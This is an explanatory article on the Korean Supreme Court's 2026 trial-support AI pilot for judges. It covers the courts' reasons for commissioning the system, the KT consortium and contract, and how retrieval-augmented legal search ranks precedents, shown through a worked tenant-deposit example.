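# South Korea's trial-support AI system for judges

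## What did South Korea's courts open in February 2026?

On 13 February 2026 the Supreme Court of Korea announced the pilot of a generative AI system that looks up the law for judges and court staff. Its Korean name is *jaepan jiwon AI*, or trial-support AI. The system runs on the courts' internal network, and the public has no access to it. The National Court Administration (NCA), the Supreme Court's administrative arm, manages the project, and the KT consortium, a group of four companies, is building the system under contract.

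A user types a question in ordinary sentences. In a hypothetical lease dispute, a judge might ask whether a landlord may deduct the cost of repairs from the tenant's deposit. As Choi (2026) reported in *"AI to Assist Judges"... Court Pilots AI Trial Support System*, the software identifies the legal issues in the question, searches for related material and returns a summary of the main points. It also provides the precedents or statutes behind the summary so that the judge can check it. A plain keyword search would return every document that contains "deposit" and "repairs". The useful ruling might be far down that list, or missing because the court used another word.

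The material includes Supreme Court precedents, lower court judgments, statutes, Supreme Court rules, official interpretations, practice manuals and commentaries. It also includes every ruling since 2013, according to The Korea Times' *AI expected to streamline dockets, reduce backlogs in Korean courts*. Choi calls these documents training data, which ordinarily means that developers used them to adjust the model itself. A program that searches first and then summarises mainly needs the documents for searching, though they could serve both purposes.

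The first phase only does legal research. It does not read the case record (the complaint, briefs, evidence and transcripts in a lawsuit), draft the judgment or decide anything. The judge still has to read the file, work out what the parties disagree about and turn that into a question before the system can help. The Korea Times reports that a second phase, which the courts hoped to develop as early as 2026, would read the case record, and that checks of a judge's draft ruling for logical errors or awkward phrasing would come later. The Supreme Court warned at the launch that some answers may be inaccurate or incomplete, and it left the final check to the user.

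Korean judges were already used to working on screen. JUSTICE, a case-management system that the Supreme Court completed in 2007, keeps trial schedules, tracks cases' progress and lets judges draft judgments electronically, according to the Supreme Court of Korea's *Digitalization Progress*. Unlike JUSTICE, the trial-support AI composes text. Litigants filed 87.2% of civil cases electronically in 2023, according to an overview from the Supreme Court of Korea, so much of the material a second phase would have to process is already digital.

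Several other Korean projects are easy to confuse with this one. The Sentencing Commission, an independent body affiliated with the Supreme Court, has its own sentencing-support AI project, whose separate budget 최 (2026) set out in *법원 AI 예산 108억원 편성하고도 집행 0원* for the news site iNews24. The NCA is also planning a search service that would let the public find judgments by asking in everyday language, as the business daily 이데일리 (Edaily) reported in *법원, AI 활용 '지능형 판결문검색 시스템' 구축 추진* (2026). Since 14 July 2026, civil servants outside the courts have had a pilot AI legal assistant, which the law firm Shin & Kim described in *공무원이 직접 만든 'AI 법령 비서' 시범 개시* (2026).

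### The courts and the NCA

South Korea's ordinary courts have three tiers. The lowest tier has 18 district courts with 42 branches, which try civil and criminal cases, and specialised courts for family, administrative and bankruptcy matters. The middle tier has high courts in six cities and a specialised court for intellectual property. The Supreme Court in Seoul hears final appeals. The judiciary had 3,150 judges, according to the Supreme Court of Korea's 2024 overview. Judges usually change posts every two to three years and may handle criminal, civil or administrative cases. A judge can therefore be assigned to a field of law they have not worked in for years, which is one situation where a quick way to find precedents would help.

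A single judge hears most cases at first instance. A panel of three hears cases involving larger sums or more serious crimes, according to a profile of South Korea by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the United States federal courts. Three judges also hear every high court case, reviewing both the facts and the law. The presiding judge runs the hearing, and the other two, called associate judges (*baeseok pansa*), are usually more junior. Appeals from a single judge's decision normally go to an appellate division of the district court, while appeals from a panel's decision go to the high court.

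The Supreme Court has 14 justices, including the Chief Justice. Twelve of them sit in three panels of four, and a panel can decide a case only if all its members agree. Otherwise the case goes to the full bench, which needs at least two-thirds of the justices present. On 28 February 2026 the National Assembly passed a bill to raise the number of justices to 26 over three years, starting in 2028, according to The Korea Times (2026). A separate Constitutional Court stands outside the three tiers of ordinary courts. Before 12 March 2026 it could not hear complaints against court judgments, but it can now review their rulings, including the Supreme Court's, for breaches of constitutional rights (Verfassungsblog, *Bringing the Courts to the Constitution*, 2026).

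The fourteenth justice serves as Minister of the NCA and so hears no cases. The NCA's duties under Article 19 of the *Court Organization Act*, as translated by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI), include personnel, budgets, facilities, statistics, litigation affairs and the study of judicial systems. In 2024 the NCA had 956 employees, of whom 21 were judges. It answers to the Chief Justice, and significant matters of court administration need the approval of the council of Supreme Court justices. The NCA, which commissioned the trial-support AI, is therefore part of the judiciary and not a government ministry.

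In August 2026 Kim Seung-won, a lawmaker of the ruling Democratic Party, proposed abolishing the National Court Administration (NCA), replacing it with an office that only carries out decisions, and setting up a judicial administration committee, the daily 서울신문 (Seoul Shinmun) reported in *대법관 '서면 제청' 논란에 與 '법원행정처 폐지론' 다시 수면 위로* (2026). The NCA still existed on 30 November, when elected representatives of the country's judges made several requests of it, according to 최 (2026), in *'조희대 탄핵'에 법관대표들 제동…"재판독립 뿌리째 흔들어"*.

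### What a precedent counts for

South Korea is a civil-law country. Judges decide cases from the constitution, statutes and regulations, and past rulings don't have the general binding force they have in England or the United States. Under a narrow exception in Article 8, a higher court's decision binds the court below "with respect to the case in question" (KLRI translation). If the Supreme Court rejects a high court's reading of a lease clause and sends the case back, the high court must apply the Supreme Court's reading to that landlord and tenant. A judge in another case with an identical clause is formally free to disagree.

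In practice judges look to earlier rulings for guidance, as the Federal Judicial Center notes, and those of the Supreme Court carry the most weight. This is largely because most cases can be appealed to the Supreme Court, so a judge who departs from its settled view can expect the losing party to appeal, probably with success. The Supreme Court's precedents also tend to last, because under Article 7 only the full bench, not a panel of justices, can change an interpretation of the law that the court has already adopted. Until it does, the older interpretation is the safest guide to how an appeal will end.

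Much of a trial judge's legal research consists of finding the Supreme Court ruling on the exact point at issue and checking that no later ruling has replaced it. A ruling on a similar but different point is of little use. A superseded ruling is worse, because an answer based on it can look well supported and still lead to a reversal. So for a system of this kind, choosing the right precedents matters at least as much as summarizing them fluently.

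### How such software writes, and how it goes wrong

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text. It writes an answer by predicting what comes next, usually a word or piece of a word at a time, and adding each prediction to the text before making another. This procedure does not by itself check sentences against a source.

Hallucination is the common term for false output that a model presents as fact, and The Korea Herald's *About 80% of Korean judges encounter AI-generated fake legal precedents* (2026) uses it in this sense. In law, the typical example is a nonexistent court decision with a plausible date and case number. Once a lawyer or litigant cites such a decision in a filing, it becomes an invented precedent, or a "ghost precedent", a phrase used in The Straits Times' *AI 'ghost cases' haunt South Korean courtrooms* (2026).

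In retrieval-augmented generation, the software first searches a document store for passages relevant to the question, and the model then writes its answer from those passages. Shin & Kim, explaining the civil servants' assistant, describe the method as a way to minimise hallucination by basing answers on accurate internal data. It cannot eliminate hallucination, because the search may return the wrong passages and the model may misstate the right ones. The Supreme Court outlines the trial-support AI as a search followed by a summary with its sources, which fits this pattern.

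### Timeline

- April 2025: A plan for an AI platform for judges, which the judiciary had prepared for an internal meeting in October 2024, is public by the middle of the month, as Yoo (2025) reported in *AI platform for judges planned in South Korea, marking endorsement for AI*.
- July 2025: The NCA signs a four-year contract worth about 14.5 billion won with a private consortium, according to 최's budget report.
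- 13 February 2026: The Supreme Court announces the pilot of the first phase, as Choi reported.
- March 2026: The NCA's date for starting to send judges nationwide a guide to the safe use of commercial AI tools, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Guidebook for Judges on Safe Use in Trials Released*.
- April 2026: The NCA signs the contract for the project's second year, according to the same budget report by 최.
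- 9 June 2026: The NCA announces its plan for a public AI search of judgments, as 이데일리 reported.
- 14 June 2026: The Straits Times reports that the NCA is considering fines and changes to the law against invented precedents.
- 28 September 2026: The trial-support AI is still in pilot operation, according to 이데일리's *법원공무원, AI에 밀려날까…'감축 아닌 재배치' 제안* (2026).
- 6–16 October 2026: The Supreme Court surveys 360 judges about false citations, as The Korea Herald reported.
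- 12 October 2026: The lawmaker Kim Dong-a criticises the courts for leaving their 2026 AI budget unspent through September, as 최 reported.
- 2 November 2026: The Supreme Court publishes the results of the survey, according to The Korea Herald.
- 23 November 2026: Judges complain of irrelevant results from the trial-support AI in 이데일리's *"엉뚱한 판례만 주르륵"…판사가 외면하는 '재판지원 AI'* (2026).
- 30 November 2026: Judges' representatives ask for new procedural rules on careless AI-written filings, according to 최's report on their meeting.

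## Why did the courts commission their own system, and who is building it?

The idea came from judges before the NCA took it up. In 2023 a group led by judges founded an AI community inside the courts, with 33 members at its first meeting. Its president, Lee Suk-yeon, then a senior judge at the Patent Court, said the group was a response to workload. Judges were getting older, case records were getting longer, complaints about slow trials continued, and support staff had not improved to match other countries. Members hoped AI could take over basic tasks and free judges for harder work, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Launch of 'Artificial Intelligence Community' for Research Supporting Court AI Trial Work*. Some members programmed small tools themselves. A group at the Patent Court worked with KAIST, a science and technology university, to test whether a small language model could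 summarise the parties' written submissions.

Cheon Dae-yeop, who became head of the NCA in January 2024, called in his inaugural speech for plans to use AI in trials and for new ways to shorten them. Later in the first half of that year, the NCA held its first AI lecture for judges and court staff. About 108 people attended in person and about 40 more online, according to the Asia Business Daily's *The First Step in Creating an AI Ecosystem within the Court*. The speaker, NCA official Lee Nam-seok, raised two constraints that have shaped the project since. The first was that court data must not leak to outside companies like OpenAI or Microsoft, so the NCA preferred to run any system on its own servers. The second was that legal AI takes a lot of money and people, so the NCA was still working out which functions it could manage.

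The AI community also asked its member judges where the courts most urgently needed AI. Of the 29 who answered, 19 chose a tool for finding similar judgments, 17 chose search systems and 16 chose summaries of briefs. The respondents had all joined a group about AI and made up less than 1% of the judiciary, so their answers are weak evidence about judges in general. Their choices do match what the NCA built first.

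From December 2023 to November 2024, researchers at Seoul National University studied for the NCA how courts used AI in the United States, Germany, Austria, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Chatbots, Verdict Prediction, Compensation Claims... Foreign Courts Expanding AI Usage* (2025). They proposed chatbots and online mediation for the Korean public, and AI assistance for judges. They were warier of a system for evaluating sentences, which they thought raised problems of legitimacy and fairness. The NCA treated the study as reference material and did not commit to any one proposal.

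By April 2025 the NCA had a plan and a budget. It published a presentation describing a platform of several models and applications, to be built in steps over four years, according to MLex's *South Korea judiciary to build AI platform to help judges* (2025). Its strategy report gave a budget of 16 billion won and a completion date of 2028, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Summary of Case Issues... Court Develops 'Trial Support AI'*, and listed functions well beyond search. On 28 April the NCA launched a Judiciary Artificial Intelligence Committee, chaired by Lee Suk-yeon, by then a Supreme Court justice, to set the direction and check the development work. A briefing for companies and academics followed two days later, according to the Asia Business Daily's *AI Technology to Be Used in Judicial Proceedings*.

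In June, two senior judges said AI could help courts handle trials faster and more transparently but should not replace a judge's conscience (Yoo, 2025, *AI can help, not replace, judges to better handle trials*). On 21 July, less than twelve weeks after the briefing, KT announced that it had signed the contract.

### How slow are the courts?

Both the strategy report and the contract announcement presented the system as a remedy for slow trials. Under South Korea's Civil Procedure Act, a court should give its first-instance judgment in a civil suit within five months. Courts did so in 65.1% of the roughly 5.3 million civil suits they handled between 2016 and June 2020, according to the Asia Business Daily's *3 Out of 10 Civil Cases Exceed Sentencing Period* (2020). The number of cases that took more than two years rose from 5,558 in 2015 to 9,499 in 2019.

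In August 2026, the Supreme Court reported on a pilot in which two district courts set up special panels for everyday civil disputes, such as claims for rental deposits. The panels finished their cases in 91 days on average, according to 서울신문's *법원 민생사건 재판부, 전세사기·임대차분쟁 평균 3개월내 해결* (2026). That was 132 days faster than ordinary civil cases, according to 이데일리's *민생사건 적시처리부 시범운영 4개월…일반 민사보다 132일 빨라* (2026). These figures imply a more recent average of about 223 days, or a little over seven months, for an ordinary civil case before a single judge. A commentary in the Asia Business Daily gives a much longer average of 420.1 days for civil trials, and 223.7 for criminal ones, but these numbers probably describe only cases before three-judge panels, and from around 2022.

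Criminal trials are getting slower too. The number of defendants whose first-instance trials took longer than the statutory six months rose by more than 7% in 2025, according to 이데일리's *형사 1심 사건 줄었는데…재판 불복은 되레 급증* (2026).

The figures only partly support the idea that rising caseloads led the courts to commission their own system. The Asia Business Daily's *Era of 7 Million Lawsuits* (2025) reports that courts received 6,915,400 cases in 2024, up 3.7% from 2023. *지난해 법원 소송 686만건…전년보다 0.75% 줄어* (홍석희, 2026) reports that they received 6,863,796 in 2025, down 0.75%. With 3,150 judges, that is almost 2,200 filings per judge, though most are not full trials. The 2024 total included 4.7 million civil matters, whereas there were about 1.2 million first-instance civil suits a year between 2016 and mid-2020. Much of the rest is quicker work such as payment orders.

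The mix of cases probably matters more than the total. New first-instance criminal cases fell in 2025, but three-judge panels, which try the more serious cases, received their most in ten years (김, 2026, *전체 1심 형사사건 줄었는데…합의부 사건은 10년 새 최다*). The judiciary is also due to gain 370 judges over five years, an increase of about 12%.

### How much of the delay is legal research?

Based on figures in the Asia Business Daily's *Serious Delays in Trials and Investigations*, the average civil suit in 2021 waited about five months for its first hearing, and the average civil appeal waited about eight. For a first-instance suit, that wait alone used up all the time the law allows for reaching judgment.

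An older survey of judges supports this. Asked which cases were the hardest or most time-consuming, 514 judges (75.8%) chose cases with extensive materials, 14.6% chose cases with many complex issues, and only 6.5% chose cases where precedents were missing or the law was unclear, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Judges' Top 'High-Difficulty Cases'*. These answers suggest that reading the file is a bigger burden than finding the law. The same pressure prompted a proposal for five-judge panels in exceptional cases, which 홍윤지 (2026) described in *기록만 수천장 '복잡사건'에 판사 번아웃*, a report on judges burning out over records thousands of pages long.

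However, the survey asked about the hardest cases, and research could still take many hours across the ordinary ones. A high court judge said in 2024 that reviewing similar precedents was among the most time-consuming parts of writing a judgment. Cases also queue for a first hearing, so any time judges save on each case shortens the wait for everyone in the queue.

How much faster depends on the share of working time that goes to research, which neither the survey nor the judge's remark gives. If research takes a fifth of judges' time and the system halves that, they would get a tenth of their time back and could handle about 11% more cases, close to what the 370 extra judges would add. If research takes only a twentieth, the gain is under 3%. Both estimates are generous because they assume that checking the system's answers takes no extra time.

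Some delay has nothing to do with how fast a judge works. Criminal appeals at the Supreme Court took almost a month longer in 2026, while seats on the court stood vacant because of a dispute between the presidential office and the judiciary, according to 세계일보's *대법관 공백 장기화… 형사 상고심 처리 한 달 늘었다* (2026). And the special panels for everyday disputes were quick because of how the courts organised them, with no new research tool involved. (Their 132-day lead is likely an overestimate. They took a selected type of case, more of their cases ended in settlement, and a pilot of four months can only count cases that finished within it.)

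The first phase therefore addresses what is likely a minor cause of delay. The second phase, in which the system would read and summarise case records, is much closer to what judges complain about. The judges' group had also started with summarising, in its KAIST experiment on submissions.

### Buying a service or building one

The NCA could have paid for a commercial service but chose a system inside the court network. The reason it has given most consistently is confidentiality. A judge's question can reveal something about an undecided case. For example, a judge who asks how much a landlord can deduct for repairs may already have decided that some deduction is allowed. The confidentiality argument is much stronger for the later phases than for the first, because a system that reads case records also handles the parties' briefs and evidence.

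Keeping data away from an outside company only helps if the court's own network is secure, and its security record is poor. North Korean hackers had previously caused a large leak. At the start of October 2026, 정 (2026) reported in *법원 해킹 시도 올해만 24만건…보안예산 10억원 '늑장 발주'로 날렸다* that hackers had made some 240,000 attempts on the network that year, and that the NCA had ordered new security equipment so late that its entire budget of 1 billion won for the purpose lapsed. Building the system in-house gives the NCA control over who is supposed to have access, but it doesn't guarantee that the data is safe, and a large commercial provider might well protect its servers better.

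Independence is the other reason the Supreme Court gave at the launch. Courts decide cases against ministries, so it would be awkward for judges to do their research on a ministry's computers. But building a separate system can take longer. Three ministries built the civil servants' legal assistant in about a month because the government's shared AI platform already had a search-and-answer system for legal information, according to Shin & Kim. That was a year after the courts signed their contract, and it is unclear whether the platform had such a system in 2025. Even if it did, a judiciary that wants to stay apart from the executive would have had trouble using it.

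Control of the data is another reason for the courts to have their own system. KT says it is building a database of more than 8.38 million source documents, including complaints, briefs and transcripts as well as judgments. A company selling to the general public would not normally have such a collection. Chung Tae-ho, a law professor at Kyung Hee University, told The Korea Times that the system's performance would depend on how systematically the judiciary had accumulated and organised such records. If he is right, these records are the courts' main advantage over any outside product.

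Cost is a weaker objection when calculated per judge. Spread over 3,150 judges and four years, the contract comes to about 96,000 won (roughly $69) a month for each judge. That excludes the cost of the NCA's own staff and later running costs, but court staff also use the system, which lowers the cost per user.

Slow updates and weaker models are more serious problems. A closed network cuts the system off from live sources, so someone has to add new statutes and rulings, and the answers are only as current as the last update. An expert interviewed by 이데일리 in November 2026 argued that legal AI needs a connection that exchanges data in real time for this reason. Even a few weeks' gap could leave a judge relying on a superseded ruling.

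A closed network also rules out any model offered only over the internet. The courts can use only models they can install on their own machines, and these are often not the strongest ones. 이데일리 reported judges' complaints that the trial-support AI compares poorly with general AI services.

The courts do use some commercial AI. The court library has used Lexis+ AI, a legal research product from the publisher LexisNexis, since January 2025. Staff can ask it about foreign law in Korean, according to the vendor's own page, *대한민국 법원도서관, 법률 생성형 솔루션 Lexis+ AI 실무에 활용하여 국제 역량 강화*. The Asia Business Daily reported that the NCA's guidebook for judges also covers ChatGPT and Gemini. These choices would be consistent with a rule that allows commercial products but keeps court data inside the courts. A general question about German contract law need not contain anything from a Korean case file, and it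 would make little sense for a court to build a foreign-law database from scratch.

### The KT consortium and the price

KT, which leads the consortium, is a telecommunications company that also develops language models. It had already built a legal AI system for its own legal department, using about 100,000 items from its lawsuits, contracts and legal advice, according to the Asia Business Daily's *KT Introduces AI to Legal System*. In the courts' project, KT designs the overall platform and supplies the models.

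LBox, a legal technology startup, brings experience of running a commercial AI service for legal work. Konan Technology brings search software and data labelling, which means marking up documents so that software can sort and learn from them. The fourth company, MT Data, is an AI firm whose share of the work is less clear. The Asia Business Daily's *KT Embarks on 14.5 Billion KRW "Supreme Court AI Platform" Project* relayed KT's own announcement, which credited the win to KT's line-up of law-specialised models, LBox's experience and Konan's tools.

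None of these companies works only for the courts. Konan has also taken part in the Ministry of Justice's new criminal justice information system, and in June 2026 it won a 6.55 billion won contract for a public legal search service at the Ministry of Government Legislation, as Kim (2026) reported in *Conan Technology Wins Ministry of Government Legislation's 'Generative AI Legal Search' Project*. KT has lawsuits of its own, as its legal database shows. There is no sign that these other interests have affected the system. But because the courts do not have separate suppliers, their independence from the executive and from private parties now depends partly on contract terms and access rules.

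Reports of the project's price differ, mostly because they describe different stages. The 16 billion won in the strategy report was a budget drawn up before the tender. 최 puts the four-year contract at 14.49955 billion won, which most reports round to 14.5 billion and which *Judiciary meets AI* (2025) converted to $10.42 million. The contract could be about 9% below the budget because bids commonly come in lower, though the NCA may also have set money aside for costs outside the contract. A third figure, 16.1 billion won "secured", looks like the same budget with less rounding and is unlikely to be additional to the contract.

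The NCA used a Korean procurement arrangement called a long-term continuing contract. The parties fix the total at the start but sign again for each year's work, which is why they signed a second time in April 2026.

### Is the system really "in-house"?

The Supreme Court said at the launch that the courts had built the platform independently within their own environment, without relying on public AI services or commercial large language models, as Choi reported. But the model in KT's winning bid was commercial in the ordinary sense of the word. Chang (2025), in *KT, Supreme Court 'AI Platform for Supporting Court Work' Construction*, reported that KT based the bid on its own language model and planned to use the project as a starting point for selling that model to other public bodies and companies.

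The model is called Mi:dm 2.0, from *mideum*, the Korean word for trust. English-language reports have also called it "Mi:um", "Mi:deum" and "Trust:um", which seems to be a partial translation, and these variations make the reports harder to compare.

KT gave more detail in March 2026, when it showed the project at a trade fair in Barcelona and named two models, Mi:dm K 2.0 and Llama K. The second name appears to refer to Llama, a family of models that Meta publishes for others to download and adapt. Financial News' *AI Goes to the Supreme Court and Schools* (2026) mentions Mi:dm and "two Llama K models", which would make three, but Lee's *KT unveils public sector AI transformation results at MWC26* (2026) counts two. Lee's count is probably right, since a Korean phrase meaning "Mi:dm and Llama K, two models" is easy to mistranslate this way.

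The system probably uses KT's Mi:dm K 2.0 and Llama K, which KT says it trained further on legal data. It is less certain which of the two models answers judges' questions in the pilot. Financial News wrote that KT "will deploy" the models, while Lee wrote that KT had used them. The court's announcement, as Choi reported it, did not name a model.

The Supreme Court's statement can still be true if "commercial" means only a service that a company runs on its own servers and sells by subscription. The courts use no such service here, because copies of the models run inside their network and the questions stay there. This addresses the confidentiality argument, but the courts still depend on their supplier. The companies build the system, although the NCA has an official for judicial AI whose duties include policy and the development of AI systems, according to the courts' official gazette for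 June 2026. If KT stopped improving Mi:dm, the courts would have to keep using an ageing model or pay to fit another one into the platform.

Bizhankook reported that the government eliminated KT from its contest to develop independent Korean foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular uses). The contest was general and did not test legal search, and KT has kept developing its models since. But the civil servants' assistant already uses models of the kind the contest was meant to produce, and judges could reasonably ask at some point why theirs does not.

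## How does the system turn a question into an answer with citations?

Whichever of KT's models writes the answer to a judge's question, other software first has to pick a handful of useful passages out of a very large collection. Public accounts of the pilot describe this process only in outline, so most of the detail below comes from how developers usually build such systems and from research on legal search in Korea and elsewhere.

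### What the pilot searches

Choi's report on the launch lists six kinds of material, and a judge would use each of them differently:

- Supreme Court precedents give the settled reading of a statute.
- Lower court judgments show how judges apply that reading to facts, such as how much a landlord could deduct for a damaged floor.
- Statutes and Supreme Court rules contain the law itself and much of the procedure.
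- Official interpretations give an authority's view of what a provision means.
- Practice manuals explain how to handle a type of case.
- Annotated commentaries discuss a statute article by article.

The 2013 starting date given by The Korea Times probably applies only to lower-court rulings. Judges still rely on decades-old Supreme Court precedents, and a research tool without them would be of little use.

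These materials also differ in authority. A commentary is an opinion about the law, but if the software ranked passages only by how well they matched the question, a commentary that matched better would rank above a Supreme Court ruling. Developers can prevent this by labelling each document with its type and giving some types more weight, but it is not known whether the pilot does this.

### Training on documents and searching them

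Choi's report calls these documents training data. Developers train a language model by feeding it text and adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, so that it predicts the text better. The model learns vocabulary, phrasing and many legal rules this way, but it doesn't store the judgments as files it can open later, so it can hallucinate a precedent when it answers from memory.

A search system keeps whole documents in a store and retrieves the relevant ones when someone asks a question. Judges can find a new ruling once staff add it to the store, whereas the model would need another round of training to learn it. Judges can also check the answer against the retrieved documents.

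According to Choi, the pilot searches for material after the user types a question. In June 2026 The Korea Herald also described it as "loaded with" precedents, manuals and commentaries.

KT says it also trained its models further on legal data, though it hasn't said which documents it used. 최 reported that the project plan also includes processing 7,243,781 judgments, complaints and briefs so that AI can both search them and learn from them. That figure is for the four-year project, not the pilot's collection. Most likely, the model learned the language of Korean law in training but has to look up the relevant law for each question.

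### Preparing the documents

Before anyone can ask a question, the developers have to prepare the collection of documents. They usually begin by cutting the documents into passages, because a judgment can run to dozens of pages and the useful part may be one paragraph. Statutes are easy to cut because they already consist of numbered provisions. *KoBLEX* (2025), a test of Korean legal question answering, split 608 statutes into about 233,500 provisions. *UK-PRBENCH* (2026) uses paragraphs from British judgments. It tests whether software, given a paragraph that cites an earlier case, can find the exact paragraph cited.

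Splitting a judgment into passages can distort its meaning. Judgments often set out a party's argument before rejecting it. If the split falls between the two, the first passage can read like a statement of the law even though the court held the opposite. Developers reduce this risk by letting passages overlap or storing the section heading with each one. They also store the court, date and case number, which the system needs for its citations.

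Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Developers train embedding models so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A passage about a "lessor" and one about a "landlord" should get similar vectors even though the words differ.

The amount of data is large but manageable on a closed network. If 7.24 million documents yield 20 passages each, there would be about 145 million passages. With a vector of 1,024 four-byte numbers for each passage, the vectors would take up about 590 gigabytes, which one large server could hold in memory. Comparing a question with every vector would be slow, so search programs usually check only the most promising groups of vectors, which means they occasionally miss the best passage.

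Most systems also build a keyword index, which lists the passages that contain each word. BM25, a common formula for scoring keyword matches, gives rare words more weight than common ones and adjusts for the length of the text. In Korean, particles attach directly to nouns, and legal terms often run together into long compounds. The software has to split these apart, or a search for *bojeunggeum* (deposit) could miss *imdaechabojeunggeum* (lease deposit).

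### A worked example: the tenant's deposit

The passages and numbers in this example are made up, and none of them comes from the courts' system. A user asks: "The contract has ended but the landlord won't return the deposit. Does the tenant have to leave the home first?" The store contains three passages:

- **Passage A**, from a civil judgment: "The lessor's duty to return the lease deposit and the lessee's duty to hand over the premises must be performed simultaneously."
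- **Passage B**, from a fraud judgment: "The defendant posed as the landlord, took the deposit from the tenant and never left the home."
- **Passage C**, from another civil judgment: "The lessor may deduct unpaid rent from the lease deposit."

Passage A answers the question. Passage C is relevant but deals with a different point, and passage B is useless.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and people can't usually read a meaning into any single one. Here each vector has three. The first stands for how much the text concerns lease deposits, the second for the order in which the parties must act, and the third for fraud. The question's vector is q = (3, 4, 0). The software compares it with a passage's vector d using cosine similarity:

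$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by their lengths, so only their directions affect the score. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Passage A has the vector (4, 3, 0), which gives (3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96. Passage C has a much longer vector, (12, 5, 0), but the extra length doesn't raise its score, which is 56 / (5×13), or about 0.86. Passage B, with (4, 0, 3), scores 12/25 = 0.48.

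Keyword search ranks the judgments in the reverse order. The question and the fraud judgment both use the everyday words for landlord (*jibjuin*) and tenant (*seibja*). The two civil judgments use the legal terms *imdaein* (lessor) and *imchain* (lessee), so the only important word they share with the question is "deposit". Suppose the keyword scores, scaled from 0 to 1, are 0.2 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.3 for C.

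The system now has to combine the two results. *Multimodal Multi-Agent Empowered Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) does this for precedents with a weighted average:

$$\text{Score}=\alpha\cdot\text{BM25}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\cos(q,d)$$

The developers choose α, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much keywords count. With equal weights (α = 0.5), the fraud judgment ranks first. Passage A would rank first only if α were below 0.375.

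A better remedy is to rewrite the question in legal terms before searching. The system could turn it into "lessor's duty to return lease deposit, lessee's duty to hand over premises, simultaneous performance". Suppose the keyword scores then change to 1.0 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C, and the cosine similarities stay as they were for simplicity. Even with equal weights, passage A now leads by a wide margin:

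| Passage | Cosine similarity | Keyword score | Combined score | Combined score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: simultaneous duties | 0.96 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| B: fraud | 0.48 | 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| C: deducting rent | 0.86 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Another way to combine the lists is reciprocal rank fusion, which uses only each passage's rank and ignores its original scores. It adds up 1/(k + rank) for the passage across the lists, where k is commonly 60. Before the rewriting, passage A ranks first by vectors and third by keywords, while B ranks third and first, so they tie at 1/61 + 1/63. The method is simple and often works well, but it gives a poor list as much weight as a good one.

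Many systems then re-rank the leading passages with a slower model that reads the question and each passage together, so it can detect that passage B concerns someone who only posed as a landlord. Running this model on millions of passages would take far too long. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) describes an alternative for Canadian cases, in which keyword and vector search each return 1,000 candidates and the software re-ranks them using 34 measured features.

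Suppose re-ranking leaves passages A and C. The software gives the language model the question, both labeled passages, and an instruction to answer only from them. The model might write that the tenant does not have to leave first, because both duties are due at the same time (A), and that the landlord may subtract unpaid rent (C). The software can then replace each label with the court, date and case number from the store.

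With this design the model never has to write a case number, which removes the easiest way to invent a precedent, but other errors are still possible. Judgments cite other judgments, so the model could copy a case number out of passage A and present a ruling that it never received. It could also write that the lessor may deduct repair costs and attach passage C, which mentions only rent. The judge would then see a real citation that doesn't support the sentence. Another program can compare each sentence with its source. In November 2026, 이데일리 named stronger automatic verification as one of the technologies the judiciary's AI depends on.

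An answer can also be correct but incomplete. A tenant who moves out before getting the money back can lose priority over the landlord's other creditors, unless a court first orders the lease entered in the property register. This rule is in none of the three passages, so a model that answers only from them would leave it out.

### What makes Korean law hard to search

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested search methods on open-ended Korean questions about statutes. Vector search consistently beat BM25, a keyword method, which the paper attributes to the gap between users' everyday wording and statutory language. Adding reciprocal rank fusion made the results slightly worse. A method that also followed the explicit links between statutes did better than vector search alone because it found provisions whose wording did not resemble the question. In the deposit example, these links could lead from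 the general rule on leases to the provision on registering a lease.

Research on Chinese cases suggests the opposite. *When Rules Learn* (2026) found that BM25, a keyword search method, had the highest average recall (the share of relevant cases found) at 58.69%, ahead of both general and legal embedding models. At 100 results, two of the embedding models did between 7% and 21% worse than BM25. Both papers may well be right, since one tested searches of statutes and the other tested searches of whole cases, where exact legal terms matter more. Judges also know the legal terms, so keyword search would probably serve them better than it served the users in the Korean test. These are good reasons to use both keyword and embedding search in a system for judges.

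A Korean case number combines a year, one or two syllables for the type of case, and a serial number. The numbers of two unrelated cases can differ by one digit, and an embedding model may give them nearly identical vectors. A keyword index can tell them apart because it matches the exact string. The year is when the case reached the court, not when the court ruled, so the software can't tell from the case numbers which of two rulings is newer.

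**Amended statutes.** A criminal judge often needs the law as it stood when the defendant acted, which may differ from the current version. According to the Asia Business Daily, the NCA's strategy report listed finding that earlier version as a planned function. Two versions may differ by a single number, such as a maximum sentence, so their vectors will be almost the same. The system therefore has to store old versions with their dates and filter searches by date. *KoBLEX* included only statutes currently in force, so a good result on that test would not show that a system can find the right past version.

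An overruled decision and its replacement discuss the same point in much the same words, so similarity to the question doesn't show which one is still good law. The older one may even match the question better. Each overruled decision in the store therefore needs a label. Adding these labels takes legal work, because the Supreme Court often names a few earlier rulings and then overrules all others "to the same effect" without listing them. Someone has to read the earlier rulings to decide which ones the court meant.

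Using a single vector for an entire long judgment blurs together the facts, the arguments and the ruling. The largest Korean test of case search suggests this is a serious problem.

### How well search works on Korean cases

That test comes from *LegalSearchLM* (Kim, Lee and Hwang, 2025). Its lead author, Chaeeun Kim, works at LBox, one of the four companies in the KT consortium. The researchers collected 1,226,814 Korean criminal cases and sorted about 86% of them into 411 types of offence, which are narrower than the official charges. For example, defamation by revealing true facts and defamation by false allegations share a charge title, but they fall under different provisions and count as different types.

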